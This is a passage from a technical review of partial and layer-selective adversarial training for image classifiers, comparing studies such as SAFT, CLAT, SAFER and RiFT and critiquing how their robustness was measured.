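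Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, and on ImageNet the middle ones were important too. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects in large images cover more pixels, so the network needs layers that take in a wider area. They also point out that the initial modules contain only a small share of the weights. Their ImageNet experiment also used a different budget and training method, so image size may not explain the whole shift.

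They conclude that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. The detailed tables from Bakiskan and colleagues contradict both parts of that claim, at least for one ResNet.

### The order of training

Bakiskan and colleagues trained a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, then retrained either the early or the late layers with the other layers frozen. Both the initial training and the retraining could be clean or adversarial, which makes eight combinations. Four of these used the same kind of training both times, so they show the effect of freezing and retraining alone. Adversarial training used an attack with ten PGD steps, and testing used one with 100 steps of 1/255 from a random start.

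The table gives the ResNet's accuracy under attack for the other four combinations. In each code, the first two characters describe the early layers and the last two describe the late layers. A stands for adversarial training and N for natural (clean) training. Layers marked 1 were frozen after the first training, and layers marked 2 were retrained. The columns show how many of the 17 main convolutional layers count as early.

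| Early layers | Late layers | Code | 5 early | 9 early | 13 early | 17 early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, frozen | Clean, retrained | A1N2 | 1.43 | 12.47 | 29.34 | 45.05 |
| Adversarial, retrained | Clean, frozen | A2N1 | 13.58 | 29.83 | 45.81 | 49.08 |
| Clean, frozen | Adversarial, retrained | N1A2 | 43.10 | 17.45 | failed | failed |
| Clean, retrained | Adversarial, frozen | N2A1 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

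Full adversarial training gave 48.38%, and fully clean training gave 0%. "Failed" means that the network learned nothing and guessed at random.

The networks in the first two rows have the same adversarially trained layers but differ in which layers were trained last. With 13 early layers, accuracy under attack is 29.34% if the late layers were trained last and 45.81% if the early layers were. A likely reason is that the training attack runs through the whole network, so early layers trained last can adapt to the particular late layers that follow them. When the late layers are trained last on clean images, training does not penalize them for amplifying any perturbation that still reaches them.

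The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they froze different layers. Siddiqui and Breuel got their main positive result by freezing the late layers and adversarially retraining the early ones. Bakiskan and colleagues froze the adversarially trained first quarter of the ResNet, retrained the rest on clean images, and found no gain in accuracy from the frozen layers. Adversarially trained early layers are therefore not sufficient, since training the later layers on clean images afterward can undo most of their benefit.

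The third row suggests that adversarially trained early layers are not always necessary either. With the first five layers frozen after clean training, adversarially training the rest gave 43.10% accuracy, about five points below full adversarial training. Those five layers correspond to the first two modules, which Siddiqui and Breuel found important. Late layers can apparently compensate for a few weak early ones, but not for many. Accuracy was 17.45% with nine frozen layers, and training soon failed altogether as more were frozen. Accuracy fell faster in the VGG network, to 33.45% with two frozen layers and 22.65% with three.

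Image size may explain part of the disagreement. Siddiqui and Breuel used the same ResNet design on all their datasets. In its standard form, that design shrinks a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image to 8×8 before the first group of blocks. Their early layers may therefore have performed computations that later layers perform in a ResNet built for small images.

The lowest figures in the second row should be compared with 10%, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a network that always gives the same answer, under any attack. With five retrained layers, the network classified only 16.98% of unchanged images correctly, so its 13.58% accuracy under attack shows little robustness. The retrained layers could not both resist the attack and produce features that the frozen late layers could classify. With 13 retrained layers, accuracy on unchanged images was 78.61%. Siddiqui and Breuel mixed unchanged images into each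 batch, which may be one reason their gains levelled off after about seven layers. Bakiskan and colleagues measured only 26.72% at that point.

Late layers trained on robust representations also depend heavily on them. Retraining just the first convolutional layer of the robust ResNet on clean images reduced the network's accuracy under attack from 48.38% to 13.44%.

Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment once, and accuracy varied between 44.8% and 49.1% depending on the cut-off even when both trainings were adversarial. The zeros are exact for these test images, while the 43.10% and 45.81% are only upper bounds. The two networks with those higher accuracies contain layers that were never trained on adversarial examples, so they would be good candidates for a stronger test.

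### Clean late layers on a robust base

Freezing robust early layers can still be useful in transfer learning, where a developer reuses a trained network for a new task. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started from adversarially trained Wide ResNets with 17 blocks, then reinitialised and retrained more and more of the last blocks on clean images. As they retrained more blocks, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose slightly at first, then dropped suddenly.

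Bakiskan and colleagues saw a steadier decline in the equivalent experiment. Their ResNet lost about three points when they retrained only the final linear layer, and about 14 in total when they retrained the last two convolutional layers as well. The difference may come from the training schedules, since Shafahi and colleagues used a low learning rate for just 20,000 updates.

Shafahi and colleagues also adversarially trained a network on 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, then replaced only the last layer and trained the new one on clean images. Accuracy under PGD was 25.16% when the new layer was trained on the same 50 classes and 15.86% when it was trained on the other 50. With a normally trained base, both figures were zero. Robust representations therefore carry over to new classes, but with a substantial loss of accuracy under attack.

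### Lower loss, same errors

Accuracy does not capture the full effect of adversarially training early layers. Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet, froze its first four convolutional layers (about a quarter of the network), and retrained the rest on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was 0.21%, practically the same as with no adversarial training. But its average cross-entropy loss was 27.1, compared with 49.8 for a network that was frozen and retrained in the same way but trained only on clean images throughout.

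The loss fell exponentially as more early layers were adversarially trained, with the steepest drop at the start. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore argue that the first layers do add robustness by making the network less confident in wrong answers, and that loss is a better measure than accuracy when accuracy is close to zero.

A loss of 27.1 still corresponds to a probability of about two in a trillion for the correct class. When a network is confidently wrong, its loss is roughly the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the correct one. Halving every logit would therefore roughly halve the loss without correcting any predictions. Some of the improvement in loss could come from smaller logits rather than weaker perturbations, so the improvement is poor evidence that the network is harder to fool.

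### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

Measuring the representations directly avoids the problem with logits. For each layer $l$, Bakiskan and colleagues computed the perturbation-to-signal ratio

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l = \frac{\|\phi_l(x+\delta) - \phi_l(x)\|_p}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_p}$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the layer's output and $\delta$ is the perturbation found by the attack. If the clean output has a norm of 50 and the attack shifts it by 5, the ratio is 0.1. Dividing by the clean norm makes it possible to compare layers with different numbers of activations.

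In the clean-trained network, the perturbation grew relative to the signal as it passed through the layers. Adversarial training limited this growth, and the gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers. Bakiskan and colleagues think this growth also explains why adversarial retraining fails when too many clean early layers are frozen. In their view, the perturbation is so large by the time it reaches the trainable layers that those layers cannot learn from their input.

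The ratio measures the size of a shift but not its direction, and a small shift towards another class can do more harm than a large one in another direction. The ratio also depends on the attack. PGD on the output is designed to raise the final loss, whereas a feature adversary that pushes a representation away from its original value maximises the numerator of this ratio. The values for PGD are therefore lower bounds on how far an attacker could move each representation within the budget, so a low value does not prove that a layer is stable.

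### Where PGD examples end up

Siddiqui and Breuel examined the representations in a normally trained ResNet-50. They sampled activation vectors from 100 positions in each of 1,000 images and in adversarial versions of those images. They then plotted the vectors using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

Clean and adversarial vectors already differed after the first block. After the fourth, they hardly overlapped, even though many positions must have shown only background. Two other mapping methods gave similar results. Such maps distort distances, so they show that the two groups can be told apart but not how far apart they are.

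Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on an undefended network create new representations rather than imitating natural ones, and that later layers cannot classify these new representations consistently. This would explain why retraining the later layers is not enough. They also suggest that unusual activations could help detect adversarial examples.

The finding does not cover feature adversaries, whose representations resembled those of natural images in the experiments by Sabour and colleagues. A detector that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss a feature adversary. Retraining the later layers might not help either, because they cannot separate two images with the same representation at the cut-off.

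In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the maps of clean and PGD examples matched closely, even in the positions of their densest regions. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that the attacks that still succeed on such a network probably turn one natural-looking representation into another. If so, ordinary PGD on a robust network already acts much like a feature adversary, and the two attacks may find many of the same errors. Siddiqui and Breuel drew maps only for fully clean and fully adversarial training, so they don't show which pattern a network with only some layers adversarially trained would follow.

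### Catastrophic overfitting and pseudo-robust shortcuts

Early layers are also involved in catastrophic overfitting, a collapse that single-step adversarial training can cause. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD suddenly falling to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, tracked catastrophic overfitting layer by layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using single-step adversarial training with a random start and a large perturbation budget of 16/255. At different points in training, they added random noise to the weights of one layer and measured how much the loss changed. Just before the collapse, the early layers were more stable than the late ones, but they were then the first to become sensitive to noise and ended up the most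 sensitive.

The weights showed a similar pattern. A layer's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The largest singular values nearly tripled in the early layers and grew less elsewhere, which suggests that the network came to rely heavily on a few weights in the early layers.

Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from the collapsed network:

- Removing random weights from the first five layers lowered accuracy under FGSM from 26% to 6%, while accuracy under PGD rose slightly. In an ordinary network the two would normally fall together.
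- Removing the smallest weights from those layers made almost no difference.
- Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%.
- Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had much less effect.

They call the large early weights pseudo-robust shortcuts, because these weights let the network resist a single-step attack without becoming robust. The deletions are good evidence that resistance to FGSM depends on those weights, but weaker evidence that the shortcuts were masking some real robustness, since deleting a tenth of the weights restored so little of it.

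A better test is whether disrupting the shortcuts during training prevents the collapse. Lin and colleagues added a small harmful change to the weights in each update, strongest in the first layer and weaker with depth. By their formula, the fifth of 17 layers gets about a sixth of the first layer's strength and the last gets almost none. These are the resulting accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, with the same budget for training and testing:

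| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, random start | 42.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with weight changes | 43.14 | 26.04 | 15.69 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.37 | 33.13 | 21.98 |

The method prevented the collapse at all three budgets and added only 7% to the training time. Changing only the first layer's weights did not work, and changing all layers equally considerably reduced accuracy on unchanged images. The changes therefore need to focus on the early layers, and on more than one of them.

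Other researchers explain catastrophic overfitting differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that makes a network respond in a fixed way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes catastrophic overfitting to drifting weights. These accounts may be compatible with shortcuts in the early layers.

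A network with catastrophic overfitting is robust only against the attack used to train it. Ordinary PGD with several steps is enough to expose this, so no feature adversary is needed. Siddiqui and Breuel's ImageNet experiment used single-step training, so it could have had the same problem, but their 200-step test would have revealed a complete collapse in robustness.

### Recent work on shallow layers

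Two groups reported in 2026 that robustness depends mainly on a network's first layers, but they tested different threats. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial perturbations against CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They copied modules one after another from an adversarially trained CLIP into a standard one, rather than retraining layers.

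On the Caltech256 image dataset, with an attack budget of 4/255, copying only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also copying the first block's attention module raised it to 80.7%, and copying the remaining modules helped little. On an unseen dataset of flower images, copying the deeper modules gradually lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

The copied attention module's output barely depends on the image. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95, versus 0.37 in standard CLIP. They then built a defence that keeps all of CLIP's weights frozen, blurs the input slightly and replaces this module's output with a fixed one. Information about the image still reaches later layers through the skip connection.

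Their accuracy figures are probably too high. They report an average of 48.4% under AutoAttack for the version of the defence that needs no training, but only 39.2% under ordinary PGD. The AutoAttack averages are also identical to those for APGD with cross-entropy, just one of its four attacks. FAB, another of the four, gave the same accuracy at 4/255 as at 2/255 on every model they tested it on, which is a sign of a faulty test because a larger budget should make an attack more successful. FAB also left standard CLIP at 27.7%, although PGD reduced it to zero. Stronger attacks might therefore also change how much of the robustness appears to come from the first layers.

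Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, tested natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. They found that the shallow layers of a normally trained network are most robust to corruption early in training and become less robust later. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%, and returning them to an earlier state raised it to 43.1%.

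A gain of three or four points on corrupted images is weak evidence of accuracy under PGD at 8/255, because these corruptions were not chosen to fool the network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the improvement from further training appeared in the middle and late layers, but the same caution applies because it uses "adversarial" to mean blurred and noisy images.

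## Adversarial training of a few selected layers or parameters

Choosing layers by depth is crude, because neighbouring layers can differ a lot. Some researchers instead train one type of layer, or score each layer or weight and train only the highest-scoring few per cent. Most of them want to save memory or prevent robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack falls on new images while it still rises on the training images.

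The starting network matters as much as the selection rule, because it determines whether the frozen weights have had any adversarial training. They have had none if fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) starts from a network trained on clean images. In a network that was already adversarially trained, every weight has had some, and only the last phase of training is restricted to the selected weights.

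### Batch normalisation only

Batch normalisation contains very few parameters. For an activation $z$ in a given channel, it computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the running averages of the channel's mean and variance, $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. In the ResNet-20 that Walter and colleagues used, the scales and shifts make up 0.15% of the parameters.

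They trained different parts of this network on adversarial examples made with ten PGD steps at 8/255, then ran AutoAttack on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified.

| Part adversarially trained | Starting weights | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean-trained | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| Running averages | Clean-trained | 6.4 | 99.9 |
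| Scales and shifts | Clean-trained | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| Scales, shifts and averages | Clean-trained | 29.7 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus the first and last layers | Clean-trained | 26.9 | 68.2 |
| Scales, shifts and averages | Random | 43.3 | 98.0 |
| Whole network | Random | 17.7 | 58.4 |

Training only the batch normalisation layers of a clean-trained network raised its accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 29.5%. Full adversarial training reached 41.6% and also gave much higher accuracy on unchanged images.

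Updating the averages had no effect on robustness unless the scales and shifts changed too, so the averages that Bakiskan and colleagues left free to update in their frozen layers probably don't explain their results.

The convolutional filters learned from clean images were also essential. With random filters, the same training produced a network that classified more than half of the images correctly when they were unchanged but only 2% when they were attacked. Walter and colleagues conclude that the fragile features of an ordinary network can support moderate robustness, probably because the network learns to ignore some of them. As evidence, they found that the factor by which batch normalisation multiplies each activation, $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}$, was lower on average after adversarial fine-tuning.

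In the workshop paper *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar (2025) use partial adversarial pre-training to study how different ways of optimising batch normalisation layers affect robustness. In a post of the same name, Vlaar (2025) points out that earlier researchers had blamed batch normalisation for adversarial vulnerability and that removing it can improve adversarial training. The layers that Walter and colleagues used to add robustness may therefore also contribute to adversarial vulnerability.

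### A mask over individual weights

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, select single weights instead of layers. Their method, SAFT, starts from a clean-trained network, usually a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information from them. For one epoch of adversarial training, they record the average size of the gradient for each weight $\theta_j$:

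$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial L(f(x+\delta), y)}{\partial \theta_j}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation found by PGD on the output. SAFT selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores, searching only the main attention and feed-forward matrices. It then runs ordinary adversarial training with a mask $m_j$, which is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others:

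$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j\, \frac{\partial L(f(x+\delta), y)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total score on CIFAR-10 in ViT-B, a transformer with 85.2 million weights, and 43.2% in a ResNet-50. Gradients on clean images may be just as concentrated, so these shares alone do not show that robustness depends on those weights.

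Wang and colleagues therefore set the top 5% of weights to zero in a fully adversarially trained ViT-B. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, compared with 39.48% when they zeroed a random 5%. However, accuracy on unchanged images also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network needs these weights for classification in general.

The evaluation of SAFT used PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 20-step attack with the CW loss, and AutoAttack, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and includes LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

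| Network | Training | Size of trained part | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Full | 100% | 85.04 | 42.96 | 41.16 |
| ViT-B | SAFT | 3.6% | 82.55 | 44.04 | 41.61 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 5.5% | 79.51 | 41.31 | 38.63 |
| ViT-S | Full | 100% | 83.09 | 42.19 | 40.53 |
| ViT-S | SAFT | 3.7% | 78.13 | 41.11 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B | Full | 100% | 72.00 | 38.80 | 35.92 |
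| Swin-B | SAFT | 4.8% | 67.37 | 36.53 | 33.20 |

SAFT did better than LoRA with fewer trained weights. Its lead of 0.45 points over full training on ViT-B is small enough to be chance. On the other two transformers, it trailed full training by 2.1 and 2.7 points under AutoAttack, and by nearly 5 points on unchanged images. This fits the finding of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) that full fine-tuning works best overall.

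The choice of weights seems to matter a great deal. Under 20 steps of PGD, ViT-B reached 44.41% accuracy with SAFT, 25.36% when the 5% of weights to train were chosen by their gradients on clean images, and 11.92% when they were chosen at random. But all three used the same learning rate, and gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. SAFT's weights have about two thirds of the total gradient and a random 5% have about a twentieth, so the random selection initially moves only about a thirteenth as far in each step. Tuning the learning rate for each selection might close some of the gap.

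Wang and colleagues also computed the mask with four different attacks and found that any two masks shared at least 82.8% of their weights. They take this as evidence that the mask depends on the network rather than the attack. But all four were output-loss attacks, so a feature adversary might still produce a different mask. The highest-scoring weights also change during training, and after ten epochs only 56% of them were in the original mask.

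### Layers that amplify a perturbation

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, look for layers that make a perturbation grow. With $\phi_i$ for the network up to layer $i$ and $N_i$ for the number of activations there, they define the weakness of a representation and the criticality index of a layer as

$$W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_i(x+\delta) - \phi_i(x)\|_2\right], \qquad C_i = \frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

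Finding the maximum would require a separate feature adversary for each layer. To save time, Gopal and colleagues run a single PGD attack on the output and measure how far it moves every representation. The index therefore depends on the attack, as Bakiskan and colleagues' perturbation-to-signal ratio does, and it may miss a layer that only a feature adversary would exploit.

The index also depends on the size of the layers. If every activation changes by the same amount $d$, the norm is $d\sqrt{N_i}$ and the weakness is $d/\sqrt{N_i}$. A layer with a quarter as many activations as the previous one then has an index of 2, even though it has not amplified the change.

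CLAT trains the set $S$ of layers with the highest indices and freezes the rest. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i \in S} \|\phi_i(x+\delta) - \phi_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, contains a feature adversary that has no guide and targets all the selected layers at once. CLAT therefore trains against feature adversaries, although its developers tested the resulting networks with other attacks.

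The usual schedule is 50 epochs of full adversarial training followed by 50 epochs of CLAT. CLAT recomputes the indices every ten epochs and trains between one and five layers at a time. These layers hold from 0.6% of the parameters in a VGG-19 to 5.2% in a ResNet-18. CLAT trains more layers than this in total because the selection changes. In a ResNet-50, three successive selections included seven different layers.

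On CIFAR-10, CLAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 to 3.3 points on the six network designs that Gopal and colleagues compared with standard adversarial training. It also improved accuracy on unchanged images on all five designs for which they report it. These are their results for different ways of choosing layers in a ResNet-50:

| Layers trained in the second phase | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
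|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary adversarial training) | 81.38 | 56.35 | 46.22 |
| Highest index, reselected | 83.78 | 59.54 | 49.45 |
| Highest index at the start, then fixed | not reported | 54.22 | 46.08 |
| Lowest index | 82.30 | 57.01 | 47.10 |
| Random, reselected | 79.01 | 51.44 | 40.29 |

Training the layers with the lowest index worked much better than training random layers and slightly better than ordinary training. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 gave the same pattern. If the index identified the layers that most need training, choosing the lowest values should be worse than choosing at random. Gopal and colleagues treat the poor result for random layers as evidence that the index works, but some of CLAT's benefit may come from its loss, or from training fewer layers, rather than from the ranking.

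Some of the PGD gains may also be too large. For ResNet-18, the baseline accuracies of 81.46% without an attack and 53.63% under PGD are identical to those in the earlier RiFT paper, which suggests that Gopal and colleagues took them from that paper. The RiFT tests used a budget of 8/255, whereas the CLAT tests used 0.03, or about 7.65/255. The baseline loses an average of about 3.5 points for each additional 1/255 of perturbation, so the smaller budget could account for roughly 1.2 of CLAT's 1.74-point gain on that network. The AutoAttack gain of 2.38 points is probably the safer comparison.

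CLAT depends heavily on prior adversarial training. When Gopal and colleagues applied it to a clean-trained ResNet-18, accuracy under attack reached 34.45%, compared with 55.37% after adversarial pretraining.

### Sharp layers in vision transformers

CLAT did not work well on vision transformers, where it lowered accuracy under PGD. For these networks, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, chose layers by sharpness, which is how much the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ can rise when the layer's weights $\theta_i$ change slightly:

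$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} \left[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i + u, x) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i, x)\right] \approx \rho \sum_x \|\nabla_{\theta_i} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i, x)\|_2$$

The approximation treats the loss as linear over small changes, so a layer's score is the size of its gradient. The score is similar to SAFT's but applies to a whole layer. High sharpness is associated with overfitting, so SAFER is meant to reduce it in the selected layers.

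Fine-tuning normally begins after fewer than ten epochs of training on clean images and 50 epochs of full adversarial training. SAFER then trains about 5% of the layers (two of 36 in the smaller transformers) and reselects them every ten epochs. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

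The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small batches.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | Full, SGD | 75.46 | 48.10 | 43.62 |
| DeiT-Ti | Full, SAM | 77.12 | 54.45 | 45.12 |
| DeiT-Ti | SAFER with random layers | 79.15 | 65.46 | 45.38 |
| DeiT-Ti | SAFER | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
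| ViT-B | Full, SGD | 83.16 | 52.98 | 49.06 |
| ViT-B | Full, SAM | 84.45 | 53.63 | 51.84 |
| ViT-B | SAFER | 86.12 | 71.95 | 53.51 |
| Swin-B | Full, SGD | 83.36 | 50.19 | 46.89 |
| Swin-B | SAFER | 86.78 | 53.65 | 52.00 |

Most of SAFER's apparent advantage over full training with SAM under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. The advantage falls from 14 points to 5 on DeiT-Ti and from 18 points to less than 2 on ViT-B.

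Running PGD for longer would not have revealed the problem. The *SAFER* supplement reports that accuracy on DeiT-Ti was 68.50% after 20 steps and 68.04% after 100, and Gopal and colleagues conclude that the attack had converged. Even with a budget of 0.07, accuracy under PGD was 50.19%, about the same as under AutoAttack at 0.03. Feature scattering produced a similar plateau, and there too a better attack on the output found most of the errors that had been missed.

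Gopal and colleagues argue that gradient masking is absent because attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones. On DeiT-Ti, transferred PGD was weaker than direct PGD, and transferred AutoAttack was weaker than direct AutoAttack. On ViT-S, however, PGD examples computed on another transformer, DeiT-S, reduced accuracy to 64.23%, while direct PGD reduced it only to 68.89%. AutoAttack examples computed on DeiT-S also reduced DeiT-Ti's accuracy to 52.28%, compared with 68.50% under direct PGD, and this 16-point gap is a sign that PGD's gradients are poor on DeiT-Ti.

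Fine-tuning random layers gave 11 points higher accuracy under PGD than full training with SAM, but nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning only some layers can apparently make a network harder for PGD to attack without making it much more robust. Choosing the sharpest layers added nearly 5 points under AutoAttack, so the selection rule seems to help here.

Gopal and colleagues' fully trained ViT-B reached 49.06% under AutoAttack, about 8 points more than Wang and colleagues' version. The two groups used slightly different budgets and may have set up the network differently, but the gap suggests that a better-tuned baseline could have beaten SAFT.

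### The layer that matters least

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, have the opposite aim. Their method, RiFT, takes an adversarially trained network and fine-tunes one layer on clean images, hoping to regain some ordinary accuracy without losing robustness. It therefore needs the layer that matters least for robustness. With $R(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss over the dataset, the score is

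$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|u\|_2 \le 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta_i + u) - R(\theta_i)$$

where MRC stands for module robust criticality and only layer $i$ changes. To save time, Zhu and colleagues compute the adversarial examples once and keep them fixed while they search for the worst change to the weights.

This is nearly the same as SAFER's sharpness, except that the allowed change is proportional to the size of the layer's weights. In a simple ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change any output. Zhu and colleagues prove that such rescaling doesn't change their score either, but it does change the scores used by CLAT and SAFER, so their rankings can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

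The scores varied widely within a ResNet-18. In the least critical layer, the worst change raised the adversarial loss by 0.09 and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.86 points. In one of the most critical layers, the worst change raised the loss by 12.94 and removed almost all of the network's robustness.

After selecting a layer, RiFT trains it on clean images for ten epochs at a low learning rate, then mixes the old and new weights:

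$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Zhu and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that most improves ordinary accuracy while lowering accuracy under attack by no more than 0.1 points. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Part fine-tuned on clean images | No attack | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
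| Two least critical layers | 83.41 | 52.47 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| Whole network | 83.56 | 52.66 |

RiFT gained about 2 points of ordinary accuracy by changing one layer, which holds about 1.3% of the parameters in a standard ResNet-18. The unchanged accuracy under PGD is less impressive, because Zhu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by a rule that guarantees it on whatever images they used. A stronger attack could still reveal a loss of robustness.

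The choice of layer changed the result under attack by only about one point. Even with the most critical layer, the loss was just 1.15 points, because ordinary training does not move that layer's weights in the worst possible direction. Adding the second least critical layer removed the benefit of choosing carefully.

In Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments, retraining layers on clean images often destroyed robustness. The researchers replaced those layers' weights with random values before retraining, whereas RiFT makes small changes to weights that already work. Freezing the rest of the network only partly explains why RiFT preserves robustness, since gently fine-tuning the whole network reduced it by only about a point.

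### The attacks behind these results

AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, so it tests networks against more than ordinary PGD. But in the supplementary results for CLAT and SAFER, FAB alone lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did. A CLAT-trained Wide ResNet scored 45.15% under FAB and 52.88% under AutoAttack, and the SAFER-trained DeiT-Ti scored 28.15% and 50.12%. This is a problem because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB and should lower accuracy at least as much.

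The separate FAB tests may have given lower figures because they used a larger budget or a different norm. Neither supplement gives FAB's budget, and according to both, some of the additional attacks go beyond the max norm. If the budget was the same, the lower figures are the correct upper bounds and the AutoAttack results are too high. Gopal and colleagues also tested attacks that move or rearrange pixels, but those measure a different kind of robustness.

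None of the reported tests used a feature adversary. On a network trained with CLAT, such an attack should target the frozen layers as well as the selected ones, because the training penalises large shifts only in the layers selected at the time. Networks trained with SAFT or batch-normalisation-only training would test partial adversarial training more directly, because most of their weights were never adversarially trained.

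| Method | Starting network | Trained part | Strongest standard attack reported | Targeted attack? | Attack on representations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation only | Clean-trained | 0.15% of parameters | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | Yes | None reported |
| SAFT | Clean-trained | 3.6% to 4.8% of parameters in the transformers | AutoAttack | Yes | None reported |
| CLAT | Usually adversarially trained | 0.6% to 5.2% of parameters at a time | AutoAttack | Yes | In training; none reported in testing |
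| SAFER | Usually adversarially trained | About 5% of layers at a time | AutoAttack | Yes | None reported |
| RiFT | Adversarially trained | One layer, on clean images | AutoAttack, but the main results are for PGD with 10 steps | Only within AutoAttack | None in the main results |

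## Training against perturbations placed inside the network

Most of the selective methods, such as SAFT, limit which weights the trainer updates but still train on perturbed images. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the activations of a hidden layer, and the trainer can update every weight or only a few. CLAT's loss measures shifts in hidden layers, but its attack changes only the image, so it is not latent adversarial training.

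In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) perturb a hidden layer and update the whole network. Other methods restrict both the weights they train and the perturbation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) freeze a language model, perturb one of its hidden layers and train only a small added module amounting to 0.0118% of the parameters. They report a moderate loss of robustness compared with full fine-tuning.

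### The latent objective

With $u$ for the latent perturbation and $\rho$ for its budget, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|u\| \le \rho} L(g(\phi(x)+u), y) \right]$$

The trainer computes $\phi(x)$ once, then runs PGD on $u$. Each step passes only through $g$, so it takes less compute than a step of PGD on the image. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at $\phi(x)+u$. This update can also change the early layers, because $\phi(x)$ depends on their weights. Trainers usually add a second loss term. He et al. add the loss on unchanged inputs, and Kumari et al. add the loss on ordinary adversarial examples.

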